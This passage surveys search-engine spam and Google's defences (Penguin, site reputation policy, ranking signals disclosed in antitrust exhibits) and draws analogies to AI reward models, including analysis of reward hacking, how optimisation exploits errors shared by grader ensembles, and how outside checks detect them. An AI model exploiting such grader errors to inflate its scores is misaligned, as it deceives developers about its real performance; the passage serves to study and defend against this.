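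Google's warning labels had little effect. They appeared on only 2.5% of the manipulated results, and the average hacked site had been sending visitors to shops for between 13 and 32 days before it was labelled. Google typically labelled only a site's home page, but the manipulated result was often a deeper page. Labelling those pages too would have covered 49% more results.

Brand owners went to court to seize the shops' web addresses. They seized the addresses of 290 shops in the study, or 3.9%, but the spammers redirected traffic from 187 of those to replacement shops, usually within a week or two. A new address cost a few dollars, while seizing one in court could cost 50 to 100 times as much.

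This shows a limit of demotion that the Penney case does not. Penney had a famous name and only one website, so demotion hurt it, but a counterfeiter with many spare addresses loses almost nothing when Google demotes one of them. In the toy calculation, d is then close to zero, and demotion deters no better than devaluation. Many of the intermediate sites also belonged to people whose servers the spammers had hacked, so demoting those sites harmed their owners instead of the spammers.

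We can't use the study to measure Penguin's effect, because the whole study falls between the Penguin updates that Google released in October 2013 and October 2014. Spam campaigns stayed at their peak for 51 days on average, so a list that Google refreshed about once a year would have missed many of them. Google had to rely mostly on its other spam systems to catch them.

*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) covers Penguin's launch. The study tracked results for 218 drug-related searches from April 2010 to September 2013, looking for hacked sites that redirected visitors to other businesses, mostly unlicensed pharmacies. The share of such results rose from around 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of all results. Hacked sites dominated even for innocent searches such as "prozac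 side effects", so user demand alone doesn't explain the results.

The share of hacked results kept climbing for months after Penguin's launch. However, the researchers didn't set out to test Penguin, and on April 9, 2012, fifteen days before Google announced it, they upgraded their software to detect a newer kind of redirect. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore mix the effects of the two changes.

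Leontiadis and colleagues did test the ranking change of February 2011, and its timing is clearer. Search results that redirected visitors fell by 2.3% within 30 days, but rose by 15.5% between April and June. They attribute the rise to attackers finding a way around the new algorithm. Google then began to hide the search terms that had brought visitors to a site, which hacked sites had used to decide whom to redirect. Google had announced this in advance for the sake of honest site owners, so attackers had time to prepare, and redirects rose by another 9.9%.

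Some spammers faced less pressure. For *Juice* (2013), Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network of hacked sites that one operator used to manipulate search results. The network was fairly small, and its membership changed slowly compared with the networks that send spam email. They took this as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it.

### A year of product reviews

Most search spam is legal and much harder to define. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) studied product reviews, whose publishers often earn a commission when a reader follows a link to a shop. These affiliate links aren't spam in themselves, but they give publishers a reason to care more about rankings than about testing products. The researchers ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones", first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022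 until September 2023. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results.

For comparison they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages only by how well their words match the query:

| Source | Pages with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% |
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| ChatNoir | 18% |
| ClueWeb22, the web collection that ChatNoir searches | 2.35% |

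The average number of affiliate links per page also increased steadily towards the top of the commercial engines' results, with a correlation of −0.99 between rank and that average. This correlation holds only for averages over thousands of pages, and the number of affiliate links on a single page is a poor predictor of its rank.

The table does not show that simple word matching resists spam better than Google does. Website owners stuffed pages with keywords because early search engines worked like ChatNoir. Nobody does this for ChatNoir because nobody makes money from ranking there. Bevendorff and colleagues mention this explanation along with others, such as ChatNoir being worse at finding reviews and having fewer in its index. Similarly, a reward model can look robust because no policy has been trained against it.

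The changes over time are more informative. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the year, and several spam sites vanished after those in August and September 2022. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetised pages fell after some of the updates and gradually rose again between them. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, so by this measure they were not getting worse. But the pages returned by all the commercial search engines became more repetitive in their vocabulary, which may mean that the writing was getting worse.

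The researchers could not tell whether networks of manipulated links had helped the spam sites rank. They found that some of these sites had probably been sold or hijacked, and that others mixed spam with ordinary articles. Magazines and newspapers were the most common newcomers among the top sites, which suggested to the researchers that running a low-quality review section on an established site had become profitable.

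### Did spammers give up on links?

If Penguin worked, manipulated links should have become less rewarding, but the evidence for this is indirect. The first release changed about one English search in thirty, site owners pressed Google for a way to remove their penalties, and many disavowed links that they or their consultants had paid for. People don't disavow links that still help them, so the penalty probably hurt ordinary businesses with a site to lose. The best evidence would be a comparison of how much a bought link improved a ranking before and after 2012, but none of these studies measured that.

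The evidence is better that spammers changed their methods in response to defences. The counterfeiters had started to load their shop in a frame that covered the whole original page, which defeated detectors that looked for redirects. Catching this required software to render every page in full, which takes a lot of computing. In the drug searches, direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common in 2013 whenever redirects became rarer, and vice versa. However, these shifts followed defences against redirects and cloaking, and nobody has shown that Penguin caused a similar shift away from links. Hacked sites accounted for about 30% of the drug results in late 2010, well before Penguin existed.

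Spammers still exploit Google's reliance on links in a way that Penguin wasn't built to block, so spam hasn't simply moved from links to other signals. A hacked university site or a magazine's review section ranks well partly because many people have honestly linked to the university or the magazine. The spammer benefits from those links without creating any, so there are no unnatural links to detect.

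To isolate Penguin's effect, researchers would need a comparison group without the penalty, and none of these studies had one. Another search engine can't serve as that group, because a site made unprofitable by one engine's penalty may disappear from all of them. Between February and August 2023, Bing's most extreme pages lost almost 70% of their affiliate links, and Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether Bing had acted or Google's updates had put the spammers out of business.

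### Borrowed reputations and the European exception

Google's site reputation abuse policy, introduced in March 2024, covers pages that an outside company places on an established site mainly to exploit the site's standing in search. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), which is critical of European regulators, gives the example of a respected medical website that hosts a page promoting online casinos. Google's reviewers can manually demote the offending section without demoting the rest of the site.

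Separately, Google's systems can treat a section of a site as if it were its own website, so that it no longer benefits from the main site's reputation. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) says this is not a demotion. The effect is close to devaluation, since the section loses an advantage it hadn't earned and otherwise competes normally.

According to The Current, the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission about the manual demotions in April 2025, and other publishers' groups raised similar concerns. In November the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to give publishers fair and non-discriminatory access to its search engine. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the policy affected a "common and legitimate way for publishers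 to monetise their websites". Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

Both sides have a point, because this kind of spam is hard to define. In the product-review study, two of the researchers independently sorted the most common websites into categories. They disagreed in seven cases over whether a site was a magazine or a "review farm", and in five over whether it was a review farm or outright spam. Few people would defend the unreadable page in Cutts's 2012 announcement, but more would defend a newspaper that lets a partner run its coupon section. The accuracy of Google's penalties became harder to judge as their targets shifted from obvious tricks to pages that rely on a host site's reputation.

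The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In May 2026, Google offered to change its site reputation policy (Reuters, *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine*, 2026). On August 28, Google announced in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that manual demotions under the policy would no longer affect what people see when they search from the European Economic Area, though it might still separate a section from its host there. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, describes demotion as pushing a page down and separation as withdrawing a subsidy, but thinks the page may end up in much the same place either way.

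A separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, according to the Google guidance quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). Google's systems learn to rank the section independently over time, and Google gives no timetable. Google also doesn't automatically separate the sections whose demotions it lifted.

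Fourteen years after Penguin, Google still needs several general spam updates a year. Rijo reports one in March 2026 and the third of the year in August. The August update covered every language and region and introduced no new categories of spam.

The European exception may also help to show how much the manual penalty matters, which the earlier studies couldn't. Since August 30, 2026, Google can demote a page for someone searching in Chicago and leave it alone for someone searching in Madrid on the same day. Researchers could compare how such pages rank in both places. The comparison would be imperfect because the competing pages differ between countries and Google may separate some of the European sections instead. It also concerns borrowed reputations rather than bought links. Still, it would be closer to a controlled experiment than any of the studies of Google's penalties described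 here.

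## Court records of how Google combines its signals

Researchers outside Google can see its search results but not how it calculates them, though an antitrust case has made part of the calculation public. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, in part by paying browser developers and phone makers billions of dollars to make it the default. At a second trial, in 2025, the US government and a group of states asked the court to make Google share data with its rivals. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, granted part of that request.

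Much of the detail about ranking comes from two U.S. Department of Justice exhibits, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) and *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Nayak is a Google vice president, and Hyung-Jin Kim has built ranking signals there for many years. Each briefed James Allan, a computer scientist who testified for Google, while Google's outside lawyers and consultants listened. The notes are summaries of these conversations, not sworn testimony, and redactions remove several examples. Google also had an interest in stressing how much work its engineers had done, since it was fighting demands to hand over the results. But the notes include some admissions that didn't help Google, such as how much it relies on users' clicks.

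### Topicality and quality

Kim called three signals fundamental and abbreviated them as ABC. Anchors (A) are the links pointing to a page, and body (B) is the words on the page. Clicks (C) measure how long past searchers stayed on the page before returning to the search results. Google combines at least these three into a topicality score, T*, which estimates how relevant a page is to a query. In 2003, George W. Bush's biography would have scored high on anchors for "miserable failure" and zero on body, and it may have received some clicks from curious searchers.

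A separate score, Q*, estimates how trustworthy a page is. It depends largely on the site and changes little from one query to the next. Kim said quality was still "hugely important" and that people complained about it more than anything else.

In 1998 Google combined PageRank directly with the text match, but by Kim's account PageRank is now only one input to the quality score and relates to a page's distance from a known good source. Measuring distance from trusted pages would make link farms much less useful. Under the 1998 formula, even a page that nobody links to has a score of 0.15, so 1,000 new pages, each linking only to the target, would pass it 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 127.5. If only distance counts, those links add nothing unless a trusted site links into the farm, though a direct link from a hacked university site would still work very well.

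Google has more than 100 raw signals, according to Nayak, and combines them into a smaller number of top-level signals such as quality. In the full ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), the judge compared a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, with layers of simpler signals below it. He also cited exhibits suggesting that another top-level signal, popularity, uses visits recorded by the Chrome browser and the number of links to a page.

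Links therefore seem to affect the final score in at least three ways: as anchors in topicality, through PageRank in quality, and as a count in popularity. One bought link could raise all three, so a spammer has fewer separate things to fake than the number of signals suggests. The same is true of an ensemble whose graders all learned from the same comparisons. Google's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how large the overlap among its signals is in practice.

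### Why a second signal may not be enough

Nayak demonstrated the calculation by searching for "james allan umass" and opening an internal debugging window. It listed the ten main results with each page's score on every top-level signal, plus a total labelled "Final IR" (for information retrieval). Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals:

$$S = w_1 \ln r_1 + w_2 \ln r_2 + \dots + w_n \ln r_n$$

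Here the r's are raw signals and the w's are their weights. Google also designs its signals to be monotonic, so that increasing a signal always moves a page's score in the same direction.

Taking the logarithm of a signal reduces the gain from each further increase. Going from 10 links to 100 adds ln 10, or 2.30, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so a spammer who can keep adding links can keep gaining.

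In an invented example, page A has a huge number of bought links but almost no content on the topic, while page B is relevant and has a few honest links. Both signals have a weight of 1.

| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw anchor score | 10,000 | 10 |
| Raw body score | 1 | 100 |
| Total from anchors alone | 9.21 | 2.30 |
| Total from anchors and body | 9.21 | 6.91 |
| Total from anchors and body, with an anchor cap of 3 | 3.00 | 6.91 |

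Adding the body signal narrows the gap, but manipulation still keeps A ahead of B. Capping the anchor term puts B ahead.

The body signal still makes the attack harder. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the raw scores, so A needs an anchor score above 1,000 to beat B's 10 × 100, rather than just above 10 with anchors alone. That hundredfold increase would deter a prankster with a few dozen friends but perhaps not a large retailer at Christmas, whereas with the cap in place A can't win however many links it gets.

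Capping only the anchor signal would also leave the body signal open to manipulation. The owner of page A writes its text and could stuff it with keywords until the raw body score reached 1,000. A's total would then be 3 + 6.91 = 9.91, and it would win again. Google would need to limit the body signal too, as it did in its 1998 design, or rely on something the owner can't easily change.

The cap can also hurt good pages. Suppose a company's official site has an anchor score of 5,000, all from honest links, and a body score of 20, while a fan page has an anchor score of 25 and a body score of 30. Without the cap, the official site wins by 11.51 to 6.62. With it, both pages get the maximum of 3 for anchors, and the fan page wins by 6.40 to 6.00. The cap discards most of the evidence from the official site's honest links, the same kind of evidence that protected IBM from Google bombs. The right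 limit depends on how many links a good page normally has and how many a spammer can get.

### What "hand-crafted" means

Kim said that engineers had "hand-crafted" almost every signal, which sounds as if they wrote down the rules themselves. What he described is closer to curve fitting. Engineers look at data on some property of pages, choose a function to turn it into a score, and work out where its threshold should be. The function is often a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

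$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

The score reaches one half at the midpoint m, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose x counts the sites linking to a page, with m = 20 and k = 0.2. A page with 10 linking sites then scores 0.12, one with 20 scores 0.50 and one with 40 scores 0.98. Going from 40 linking sites to 10,000 adds less than 0.02 to the score, so the curve acts as a smooth cap.

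The Bradley-Terry model uses the same function to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. The reward model's score for a single answer can still grow without limit unless developers bound it separately.

Kim described Google's curves and Nayak described the logarithms, so it isn't clear how the two fit together. The public records also don't show whether or where Google's anchor curve levels off. They don't mention Penguin, so they don't show how link penalties enter the total.

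In the extreme case, Kim said, someone at Google picks the midpoint by looking at the data. For most signals, Google runs a regression, which finds the values that best match a set of examples. The examples come from the content and structure of pages, users' clicks, and labels from human raters Google employs to judge results. For instance, if raters had labelled 5,000 results as good or bad, a regression could find the m and k whose curve best separated the two groups.

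Most of these signals are partly learned from data, so they can pick up errors from it. If the raters tend to overrate long pages, a curve for page length will reward length, and so will curves for other properties that long pages tend to have. Google's signals can therefore measure different things and still share errors.

The main difference from a reward model is that engineers can adjust the fitted curve by hand. An engineer can plot a curve with two parameters, see that it rises too early, and move the midpoint from 20 to 30. Engineers can't adjust a reward model this way because its parameters are unlabelled. Kim gave ease of repair as the reason for hand-crafting: "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". He contrasted Google with Microsoft, which he said builds complex machine-learned systems that are hard to repair, and added that deep learning had made the problem worse.

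Kim was talking about a competitor during a lawsuit, so his judgement of Bing is weak evidence. The general point about small, labelled parts is more credible, because engineers can see in the debugging window which signal put one page above another. Nayak said people had reported that the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier. Google changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first. The notes don't include how it did this or how many other queries the change affected.

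### New signals against content farms

The exhibits also contain the best evidence so far that Google sometimes responded to manipulation by adding signals. Google once judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Advertisers exploited this by setting up large sites of useless articles, published only to attract searchers and show them ads. According to Kim, these content farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. Nayak said the problem required engineers to develop new signals to promote better content. Kim started the page quality team around that time, in about 2008.

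This supports the case for diversification more directly than the Google bombs do, since Google answered those with a special-purpose detector. A quality score that depends mostly on the site gives spammers something different to fake, because publishing another thousand articles doesn't make a site more trustworthy. But neither engineer gave measurements of how well the new signals worked, and Kim said people still complain about quality and that AI is making it worse. A score attached to the whole site also rewards spammers who rent a section of a respected newspaper's site.

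### The learned signals

Kim named two exceptions to hand-crafting, RankBrain and DeepRank. Both are learned models, and DeepRank uses BERT, an early Google language model. In its ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia added a third, RankEmbed, which converts queries and pages into lists of numbers and ranks a page by how closely its numbers match the query's. Google trains it on search logs and raters' scores. According to the court, RankEmbed gives better results than earlier ranking models with a hundredth of the training data.

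"Almost every signal" refers only to the number of signals, and a few learned ones may have much of the influence on rankings. The engineers' accounts of these models also don't always match. According to the notes of the January call, RankEmbed does well on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones. At the first trial, Nayak had testified that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, was particularly helpful for rare queries. The later version may have fixed the weakness, but a one-line description in a lawyer's notes can also leave out a lot.

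Google has tried to make its learned signals easier to inspect. Nayak said that DeepRank's output could be broken down into parts resembling the traditional signals, and that combining the two kinds of signal gave better results than before. Kim described a related system, eDeepRank, as an attempt to split language-model signals into more transparent components, though he said he didn't know many of its details. If this works as they described, Google can get some of the benefit of a learned model and still see why a page ranks where it does.

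Even so, Nayak said that Google was rethinking search "from the ground-up", with language models taking a more prominent role. Google saw transparency as a big advantage over Bing, but was prepared to give some of it up for better results. Its signals therefore differ from AI graders only in degree. The range runs from a curve whose midpoint an engineer picked by eye, to curves that a regression fits to data, to RankEmbed, and finally to a reward model. Google's system includes all of these except the reward model, and seems to be moving in that direction. Google's learned models are the most relevant precedent for AI graders, but they are also the part of the system that the public record covers least.

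### Why Google doesn't just predict clicks

Nayak said Google avoids ranking pages by predicted clicks, even though it could in principle use its billions of searches a day to train a model to predict them. The reason he gave was that clicks are "easily manipulated" and a "poor proxy for enhancing user experience". A misleading headline can attract a click from someone who regrets it seconds later, and a site owner can pay people or write software to click on a result.

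Google still uses clicks heavily, both as one of the three parts of topicality and as one of the sources for its regressions. A system called Navboost also counts users' clicks on each page for each query over the previous 13 months, with separate counts by location and type of device. But Google avoids treating the click as the goal. The topicality signal measures how long a visitor stays, which should catch some of the misleading headlines that a simple count would reward.

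Another of Nayak's examples involved no manipulation. An early signal compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked on it. People click more on whatever is at the top, so a page that started in first place collected more clicks and stayed there, even if the page below it was better. An engineer corrected the signal for position.

As an example of such a correction, suppose that users normally click on the first result 30% of the time and on the second 15%. For the query "currency conversion", the top result gets 30% and the second gets 18%. The top result has the higher click rate, but that rate is only average for its position, while the second result gets 1.2 times the usual number of clicks. Search engineers can make this correction only if they know that position affects clicks. Similarly, if a reward model has learned to prefer long answers, developers can correct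 for length only if they have noticed the bias.

Nayak said Google also retires a signal when engineers have built a better one, when it performs poorly, or when changes in the web have made it less effective. He didn't mention manipulation specifically, though that is one obvious way the web changes. A signal that was accurate when its designers fitted the curve may become inaccurate once page owners know about it. A reward model can also become inaccurate as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on, and developers may then have to repair or replace it.

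### Secrecy

Google discloses some of its signals. When smartphones became popular, it told website developers that it would rank mobile-friendly pages highly for people searching on phones, and it gave them a tool for making pages load faster. Disclosing these signals does little harm because the easiest way to score well on them is to build a better page, whereas buying links is often easier than making a page that other sites choose to link to.

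Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, gave the clearest statement of what Google does want to hide. The remedies ruling required Google to give approved rivals some data about the pages in its index, including a spam score for each page. The judge reasoned that rivals could then avoid wasting effort on worthless pages. Google appealed, and in January 2026 it submitted an affidavit from Reid to support its request to delay the data sharing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes the affidavit at length.

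"Fighting spam depends on obscurity," Reid wrote. If a rival leaked the spam scores, spammers who buy or hack legitimate websites could pick the ones that Google considers low-risk.

That threat is plausible and doesn't require knowing Google's formula. Reid's general claim is harder to accept in full. Site owners have known since the 1990s that Google uses links, and Google has published guidelines against manipulating them for many years, yet it still catches some bought links. Kim was more careful, saying that a leak of internal documents had already revealed the names of some ranking components but not the curves and thresholds. A spammer who knows that Google counts linking sites still doesn't know whether the curve levels off at 40 sites or 4,000.

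Google's opponents argued that the danger of sharing the data was small. Public Knowledge (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, told the court that the index data weren't trade secrets and that the judgment already had enough safeguards. Approved rivals must meet data security standards and agree to regular audits. The judge also accepted Google's proposal that rivals requalify every year (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). Each rival gets the index data only once, so leaked spam scores would gradually go out of date. These measures make a leak less likely or less damaging, but they don't address Reid's point about what spammers could do with fresh scores.

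No one has been able to test her prediction yet. In May 2026 the judge declined to delay the data sharing because it was still months away and the court had no "concrete point of reference for the harms", according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

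Secrecy would protect a reward model much less than it protects Google. Nayak said that even a few hundred pairs of queries and results would let a competitor approximate certain Google signals. He had a reason to make copying sound easy, and the judge called Google's fear that rivals would mimic its rankings "overstated". But a spammer only has to find one place where the ranking system gives too much credit, not copy the whole system. If a few hundred examples reveal even part of a signal, a training run that scores many thousands of answers should reveal far more about a reward model. Developers could get some of the protection that Google gets from secrecy by keeping a separate grader out of training and using it only to check the results. They would lose that protection once they started using the grader's scores to choose between models.

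## Theory: when adding graders reduces exploitable error

Graders trained on the same comparisons provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, and a short formula shows how much less. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) combined this formula with a limit on how much a search for high scores can gain from the remaining error. They also proved that the scores alone can't reveal a mistake that every grader makes. Researchers working on link spam had proved a very similar result years earlier.

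### How much averaging helps

Suppose J graders score the same answer. Each score is the answer's true quality plus that grader's error, so averaging the scores keeps the quality and averages the errors. Let every grader's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two graders' errors. The variance of the summed errors then consists of J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J−1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing a sum by J divides its variance by J², so

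$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With four graders and σ = 1, the variance is 0.25 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.625 if ρ = 0.5, and 1 if all four always make the same error. As J grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero but the second approaches ρ. If ρ is positive, no number of graders can bring the variance below ρσ².

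The effective number of graders is the number of uncorrelated graders that would reduce the error equally well:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Afrin and Shihab point out that this is a classical correction from survey sampling. A pollster who interviews four people in one household learns less than one who interviews four strangers, because relatives tend to give similar answers.

| Graders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
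|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 | 2 | 1.11 |

At ρ = 0.5, going from four graders to ten raises the effective number only from 1.6 to 1.8. Keeping four graders and halving the correlation raises it to 2.3. A developer who can afford more graders will therefore often do better to spend the money on making the existing ones less correlated.

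The formula is exact, but it requires scores on a common scale and errors of equal variance. Averaging a grader whose error variance is 1 with an uncorrelated one whose variance is 9 gives a variance of 2.5, which is worse than using the first grader alone. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would reduce the variance to 0.9. The correlation also has to hold for the answers the language model will produce. Two graders may make unrelated errors on ordinary answers but the same error on flattering ones, and optimisation moves the model towards the flattering ones.

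### What a search can exploit

The variance describes the error on a typical answer. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, which is more likely than most to be one that the graders overrate. Afrin and Shihab therefore studied the overstatement, meaning the chosen answer's score minus its true quality. If the ensemble chooses the best of K answers, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}]\le\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

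leaving aside any constant that the graders add to every answer to the same prompt, since that can't change which answer wins.

Here v is the averaged error's variance proxy. The proof assumes that errors average zero over the answers the model draws and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance from the formula above, but for other errors it can be larger, and the variance alone doesn't show whether the assumption holds.

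The proof bounds the largest of the K errors, which the chosen answer's error can't exceed. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the same exponentials for all K answers. The tail assumption implies that each term's expected value is at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms gives an expected largest error of at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2, and choosing λ to minimize this bound gives √(2v ln K). The K answers don't need to be independent.

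The table applies the bound to graders with σ = 1. Its last two columns give the results for the case where the answers are independent draws and true quality is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and no relation to the errors. Afrin and Shihab used this model in their simulations.

| Graders | Answers | v | Upper bound on overstatement | Overstatement in the normal model | True quality of the chosen answer in the normal model |
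|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32 | 1 | 2.63 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Four, ρ = 0.5 | 32 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Four, ρ = 0.5 | 12,500 | 0.625 | 3.43 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Four, ρ = 0 | 12,500 | 0.25 | 2.17 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The figures in the fourth column are fairly loose upper bounds. Across 120 simulated combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The bounds still show that diversity among graders can offset a larger search. Four graders scoring 12,500 answers have a worse guarantee than a single grader scoring 32 if the four are correlated, but a better one if they are uncorrelated.

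The bound also implies how much extra search an ensemble allows. One grader choosing among K answers has the same bound as an ensemble choosing among K to the power of J_eff. If a single grader can choose among 32 answers, four graders with ρ = 0.5 can choose among 32^1.6, or 256, with the same bound. An unlimited number of such graders would allow only 1,024, but four uncorrelated ones would allow about a million. For best-of-n, the KL distance grows roughly in line with ln K, so an ensemble multiplies the distance that the model can safely move by roughly its effective number of graders. This is useful, but the multiple is fixed, so enough optimisation will still exceed the safe distance.

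In the last column, true quality keeps rising as the search grows, even though the scores become more inflated. Inflated scores alone therefore do not make the answers worse, and over-optimisation never happens in this model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality eventually fell when they optimised against real reward models, so those reward models must violate at least one of this model's assumptions.

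The bound still holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the next answer's error satisfies the same conditions whatever those scores were. But reinforcement learning trains a policy to produce more of the answers its graders overrate, so the graders' errors stop averaging zero. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee doesn't cover training in which this condition fails.

### Disagreement between graders

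When graders make different mistakes, their scores differ, so distrusting answers whose scores are far apart catches some errors. A short proof shows that this method can't catch an error that all the graders share.

If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount h and every grader's error on it were lower by h, every score would stay the same, because each score is quality plus error. The average, the spread and anything else a developer could calculate from the scores would also stay the same, but the error of the average would be lower by h. A developer therefore cannot tell from the scores alone which case is real.

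Suppose three graders score an answer 7, 7 and 8. The answer may deserve a 7, in which case one grader scored it slightly too high. It may also deserve a 4, with errors of 3, 3 and 4, perhaps because all three graders overrate long answers. The graders disagree by the same amount in both cases. The shared error h can differ from answer to answer, so it can change which answer scores highest. The formal version only requires h to average zero over the model's answers to a prompt, which keeps the average error at zero.

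Taking the lowest score or the median instead of the average doesn't help here, because a shared error of 3 raises each of them by 3 too. A penalty on disagreement would subtract the same amount with or without the shared error.

Low disagreement isn't even a reliable sign of a small error. If the graders have no separate biases on particular prompts, the expected disagreement (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean) is

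$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The graders' expected disagreement and the variance of their averaged error always add up to σ². Suppose four accurate graders have σ² = 0.1 and uncorrelated errors, while four worse ones have σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9. Both groups have an expected disagreement of 0.075, but the variance of the averaged error is 0.025 for the first and 0.925 for the second, or 37 times as large. A developer who knew σ² could subtract the expected disagreement to get the variance of the averaged error, but measuring σ² requires knowing the true quality of some answers.

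The developer therefore needs an outside check, meaning evidence of quality that doesn't come from the ensemble. It could be a person who looks up the facts or a program that tests the code. A stronger language model can also serve, but its mistakes then distort the measurement. If they are unrelated to the graders' mistakes and have variance τ², they add τ² to the apparent variance of the averaged error. If the true variance is 0.625 and τ² is 0.5, the apparent variance is 1.125, and the developer can't tell the extra 0.5 from an error that all the graders share.

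The developer can solve this with two checks, by measuring the ensemble's error against each one separately and taking the covariance of the two measurements instead of the variance of either. The checks' mistakes cancel on average if they are unrelated to each other and to the graders' mistakes. In simulations, Afrin and Shihab recovered the true value of 0.625 to within 0.002. They consider the method most credible when the two checks work differently, such as an exact verifier and a judge model. Two similar language models would probably share mistakes with each other and with the graders. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise enough measurement on a real mathematics task would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

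### Fake identities

A link-based ranking counts each link as something like a vote, and a spammer can create new voters by creating new pages. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack*, a paper about networks without a central operator, argued that without an authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

In a related result, Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation score can be proof against fake identities. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of connections, so that renaming the participants changes nothing. The original PageRank is symmetric because it treats every page alike and considers only how the pages link to one another.

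*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton et al., 2018) gives a short proof that if a web ranking doesn't use a list of trusted pages, a spammer can get half of the total score without hacking or buying any existing pages. The spammer copies the entire web, page by page and link by link, without connecting the copy to the original. Nothing in the ranking's input then shows which web is real. One of the two must receive at least half of the total score, and it could just as well be the spammer's.

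No one would copy the whole web in practice, and the proof assumes that new pages are free. But it has the same structure as the proof about disagreement. Both construct a second world that has the same observations but a different truth. More calculation on those observations can't distinguish the two worlds, so some information has to come from outside.

A second signal doesn't avoid the problem if it comes from the same links. Farach-Colton and colleagues discuss HITS, a 1999 method that gives every page an authority score and a hub score. A page is a good authority if good hubs link to it, and a good hub if it links to good authorities. A spammer can easily create good hubs by making pages that link to famous authorities, then add links from those hubs to the page they want to promote. HITS had become unusable by 2007 because it was so easy to spam.

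Unlike a spammer, who can create new links, a policy can't add graders to the ensemble, however many answers it produces. Developers create the near-copies themselves when they train ten reward models on the same comparisons and count them as ten votes. If they know how correlated the models are, they can correct the count with the formula for the effective number.

### TrustRank

Kim describes today's PageRank as a distance from a known good source, which resembles a method called TrustRank. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) starts from the observation that good pages seldom link to spam, although spam pages often link to good ones. Once a person has checked a few pages, a computer can therefore spread trust outward from the good ones along their links.

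The calculation is the same as PageRank, except that the bored surfer jumps only to pages that a person has approved, instead of to a random page. So if no chain of links leads from those pages to a link farm, the farm scores zero, however large it is.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested this on 31 million websites from AltaVista's index of August 2003. To choose starting sites, they ranked sites by how much of the web could be reached by following links from them, but many of the top sites were spam. Some spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, so their own pages linked to everything in it. The researchers removed sites that were not in any major web directory, examined 1,250 of the rest by hand, and approved 178. They required each approved site to belong to an identifiable organisation, such as a university or company, so that it would be likely to stay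 good.

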